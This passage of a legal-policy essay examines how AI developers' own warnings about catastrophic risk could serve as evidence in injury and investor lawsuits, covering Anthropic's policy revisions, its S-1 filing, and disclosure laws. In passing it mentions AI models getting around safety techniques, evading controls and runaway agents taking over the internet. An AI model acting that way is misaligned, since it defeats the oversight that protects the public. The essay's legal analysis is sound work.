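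The label "forward-looking statement" comes from securities law. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many company predictions from investors' lawsuits if they come with meaningful cautions. The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic can't use this protection for the predictions in its S-1. It could still use an older doctrine, called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a prediction from being misleading.

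Neither protection applies in a personal injury suit, where the label only helps to show what the writer meant. If Anthropic marked a passage as forward-looking, a judge has a reason to read it as a prediction about later systems. The label doesn't help with a statement about the present, such as the disclosure that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

A warning can be a defense if it reaches the right person. Under § 523 of the Second Restatement, someone who knowingly accepts the risk of an abnormally dangerous activity can't recover for the harm. A business that read a specific warning against letting an agent control its furnaces unsupervised, and did it anyway, might have accepted that risk. But Amodei's warnings on podcasts don't mean that a patient in a hospital attacked by a runaway agent has accepted the risk.

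### Have the developers become quieter?

Developers' lawyers can't undo old statements, but they might tone down new ones. Commentators have pointed to several such changes. Legal exposure may have motivated each one, but competition, politics or the type of document could equally explain the milder wording.

#### Anthropic's safety policy

The most significant change took effect on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped what most readers had taken to be a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, argues that the 2023 policy never promised a pause outright. The policy's logic implied one, but a clause let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers wouldn't match them. However, employees had told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", so outsiders were not the only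 ones who read it as a pledge.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third of its AI Safety Levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests for early warning signs.

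Anthropic's explanation is competition from less careful companies. itbb observes that every step came at a higher valuation. This is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because nearly everything at a company growing this fast happens at a higher valuation.

The timing could also suggest a legal motive. SB 53 took effect less than two months before the February revision. It exposes large developers to penalties if they don't follow their published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. But Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, and its revised policy relies on published risk reports, which give plaintiffs more to quote. No public evidence shows that fear of injury suits influenced the revision.

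Critics also say that Anthropic made these changes quietly. An Effective Altruism Forum thread, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the charge that the company removed commitments on pauses and insider threats without saying so plainly. Obsolete found that the main version history didn't flag the change to the fourth-level promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Posting that copy makes it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to hide the change, although the company could have been more forthright.

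A loosened policy is easier to use in court than a tightened one, whatever the motive for the change. Rule 407 excludes evidence of later measures that would have made the injury less likely, and removing a safeguard is not such a measure.

#### The S-1

Mowshowitz complains that in the S-1 Anthropic wants "to sound as much as possible like a normal company", treats alignment as a mostly ordinary problem and plays down the danger. In early September, State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, and it largely did. In one passage quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic says that models that develop too fast for adequate safeguards "could adversely affect our business".

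Much of this is due to SEC rules, which require a company to explain how each risk affects the company or its shares. Even human extinction has to be described as a risk to the business. Anthropic's starkest phrase, "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", was in the draft that Reuters reviewed in September and was still there when Anthropic published the filing in October.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also understated its willingness to pay real costs for safety, which counts against the legal explanation. A company worried about injured plaintiffs would publicize its spending on precautions, since that spending is evidence of care. Understating it makes more sense for a company addressing investors who might resent the expense. That Anthropic was addressing investors is an inference, and Mowshowitz could be wrong about the tone.

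Investor lawsuits push developers toward stronger warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks worst-case scenarios are typical in filings by emerging technology companies and help them deal with potential liabilities. Reuters thought that few if any companies had ever warned investors of human extinction. Both can be right, because companies can routinely describe worst-case scenarios without mentioning extinction.

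#### Altman and Amodei

Altman's public tone has shifted more than once. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In June 2025 he published "The Gentle Singularity", an optimistic essay that also mentions serious safety problems. By September 2026 he agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development.

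Lawsuits don't explain that sequence well. Plaintiffs were quoting Altman by June 2023, but Raine's wrongful-death suit came in August 2025, after the gentle essay. Altman then sounded more alarmed in 2026, when many more suits were pending and he was a defendant in some of them. Washington's growing hostility to AI regulation in 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in a year later fit the dates better, but that comparison also rests only on timing.

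Amodei has mostly made his warnings more forceful over time. He told Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that as powerful systems came closer he wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly". In September 2026, Boston 25 News reports, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. A month later his company published the S-1 that Mowshowitz found muted. Anyone comparing a developer's statements over time should therefore compare documents of the same kind, such as one prospectus with the next or one system card with its successor.

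### Why going quiet has limits

Even if a developer said nothing more about extinction, a warning it gave in 2023 would still be evidence in 2027 that it had thought of the danger. Deleting old posts would make things worse, because a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant material. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable.

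Saying less can also expose a developer to a new legal claim. If a developer knows of a danger to its customers and removes the warning, a customer hurt by that danger can sue for failure to warn.

#### The tobacco comparison

Tobacco companies are the standard example of knowing one thing and saying another. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, a finding that rested in large part on the contrast between their internal documents and their public denials.

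Tobacco companies kept their knowledge of the risks confidential, whereas the leaders of AI developers have so far mostly stated their concerns in public. This openness counts in their favor on punitive damages. A developer would lose that advantage if it stopped speaking publicly while its researchers kept raising concerns internally. Its earlier warnings would make the silence more conspicuous, and jurors would want to know what had changed.

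Its staff might not cooperate either. State of AI reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Coxon and Hubinger spoke in September, while Anthropic was preparing to describe its risks to investors. SB 53 also forbids developers from retaliating against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the authorities.

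#### The dispute over Meta's lawyers

A developer can claim attorney-client privilege to try to withhold some of the internal messages that a plaintiff demands. The privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, but not the underlying facts, so copying a lawyer on an email about a failed safety test doesn't make the failure secret.

Meta's research on young people shows that an attempt to manage such records can go badly, or at least look bad. The District of Columbia sued the company, alleging that it had deceived the public about harm to teenagers. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit work on that harm in order to reduce the company's potential liability. She ruled that some of the communications fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes attorney-client privilege from legal advice that a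 client uses to further a crime or fraud. Meta said that the discussions with lawyers were routine and appropriate, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

A month earlier, former Meta researchers had told a Senate committee that lawyers had restricted their work on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the account misleading and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in that division since 2022.

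Judge Williams ruled only on access to documents, before any trial, and the exception is narrow. A lawyer may properly tell a researcher not to write "this proves we are killing people" after one small study, but a jury could see that advice very differently ten years later. If an AI developer's lawyers asked its alignment team to stop using percentages, the developer would have a sound reason, because the percentages are guesses, but it would still have to explain the request.

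#### Investors and regulators

Under Section 11 of the federal Securities Act, investors can also sue over a registration statement that leaves out a material fact the company had to include. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure omissions don't violate a different antifraud rule, but contrasted that rule with Section 11, which does cover them. Saying that something "could" happen doesn't always protect a company either. In 2023, a federal appeals court in California ruled that investors could sue Facebook for describing misuse of users' data as a mere possibility when, they alleged, it had already happened. An AI company that warns its models "could" evade controls therefore has to consider whether any of them already has.

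State of AI describes the resulting dilemma. If Anthropic's filing described the danger as its staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use it against the company. If the filing understated the danger, Anthropic's current head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it, which the article suggests might be worse.

Securities law is poorly suited to extinction risk, though, because investors sue over money they have lost. As Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Companies face the most pressure to disclose the risk of disasters that would ruin them but leave their shareholders alive. Those disasters are also the most likely to leave an injured plaintiff.

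SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that honestly and reasonably thinks the danger is small may say so. A developer may not publish a reassuring report if it thinks the danger is large, but the statute does not require its chief executive to give interviews about the risk.

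### Does using the warnings punish candor?

These limits make it hard for a developer to conceal a danger it knows about. They do less about a developer that avoids finding out, which is Ramakrishnan's concern. A company that tests its product carefully can cite the tests as proof of care, but it also produces evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no equivalent requirements.

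Strict liability should make evidence of carelessness matter less, because a careful company would pay as much as a careless one. Ramakrishnan calls it a partial solution at most, because juries would still award punitive damages, and larger sums for pain and suffering, against a company that seemed to have known of the risk.

He also thinks strict liability could make one part of the problem worse. If a developer lets the public download a model's weights and a criminal uses a copy in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model he used. If he had to use the model through the developer's own servers, the logs could show it. The riskier kind of release therefore leaves less evidence. In a negligence suit, choosing it without a good reason may itself count as carelessness, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage the developer gains from the missing evidence.

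That objection is strongest against replacing negligence with strict liability. If a plaintiff adds a § 20 claim to a negligence claim, the pressure from negligence remains. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability discourages candor more than negligence does in one respect and less in another, and that any duty to compensate will discourage it somewhat.

His argument is also about testing and disclosure, which differ somewhat from interviews. If lawsuits persuaded executives to stop estimating the chance of human extinction, the public would lose a rough guide to how worried they are. It would be worse if researchers stopped publishing the ways in which models evade safety tests, because other developers and governments need that information. A plaintiff should usually build her case on system cards and incident reports, but these are also the documents whose loss would harm society most.

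A claim for abnormally dangerous activity might penalize candor less than a negligence claim does. In a negligence suit, what a company knew counts against it, so Anthropic's frankness hurts Anthropic. But a ruling that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous would cover every developer in the state, including Meta, which has said little about extinction risk. Saying little would not help Meta on that question, though it would still help when a jury considered punitive damages.

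Little evidence so far suggests that lawsuits have stopped AI developers from speaking about risk. Anthropic published its essay, its system card and 93 pages of risk factors while several suits were pending against its competitors. But no court had yet ordered a developer to pay damages because of a warning, so these publications don't show whether such a ruling would deter developers.

#### Shielding the statements

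Legislatures could make some disclosures inadmissible, and Congress and federal agencies have done this or something like it in other fields.

| Rule | What it protects | What a plaintiff can still use |
|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board statute | The Board's accident reports, in damages suits | Its investigators' factual reports |
| FDA side-effect regulations | The drug maker's right to deny that a report is an admission | Often the report itself, to show notice |
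| Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act (1998) | Companies' statements about their readiness for the date change, as proof of their truth | Statements made fraudulently or in bad faith, and other evidence of the facts |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organizations | Medical records and other original documents |

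The 1998 act is the closest parallel. Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would stop companies from sharing what they knew about the poorly understood Year 2000 software problem, so it barred the use of their statements against them as proof. That problem had a known end date, but a similar rule for AI would have no obvious expiry, and companies would have a strong incentive to label anything that looked damaging as protected.

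Such a rule would also take away evidence that plaintiffs can't easily replace. Ramakrishnan points out that developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and that many outside experts used to work for them, may own their shares or depend on them for access. An injured person might therefore have trouble finding a qualified witness willing to testify.

#### Trading protection for disclosure

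Another approach protects developers from liability itself, rather than only limiting how their statements can be used in court. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would have given developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used their products, if the developers published detailed information about their models. The professionals would have remained answerable to their patients or clients.

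This rewards disclosure directly. The objection is that the injured person gives up a claim in exchange for a document she may never have read. A developer might also publish just enough to qualify. The bill would have done little about the dangers developers warn of, since an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers isn't assisting a professional.

#### Requiring disclosure

If the law requires a company to make a statement, the company can't withhold it for fear of lawsuits. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some statements of this kind. A company may still give less detail because it fears being sued, and it has nothing to report if it hasn't looked for a problem.

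Ramakrishnan suggests countering that with liability rules that would make ignorance cost developers more than knowledge. A developer that lost an injury suit would owe extra damages if it had failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers of a company without such investigators could be personally liable. He also suggests penalties for a developer that omitted a precaution a comparable rival was using, if the omission plausibly caused the disaster.

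He doubts that they would be enough, especially for harms large enough to bankrupt the company whatever the penalty. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that regulators should build on tort law because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging, which is one reason he also wants regulation with independent checks.

Independent checking would also change the evidence. An outside evaluator's report is not the developer's own statement unless the developer adopts it, so a plaintiff trying to prove the report's findings would generally need the evaluator to testify. That would remove some of the legal risk of candor inside the company. It would also make much depend on the evaluators, and Ramakrishnan notes that they currently need developers' permission to examine their models.
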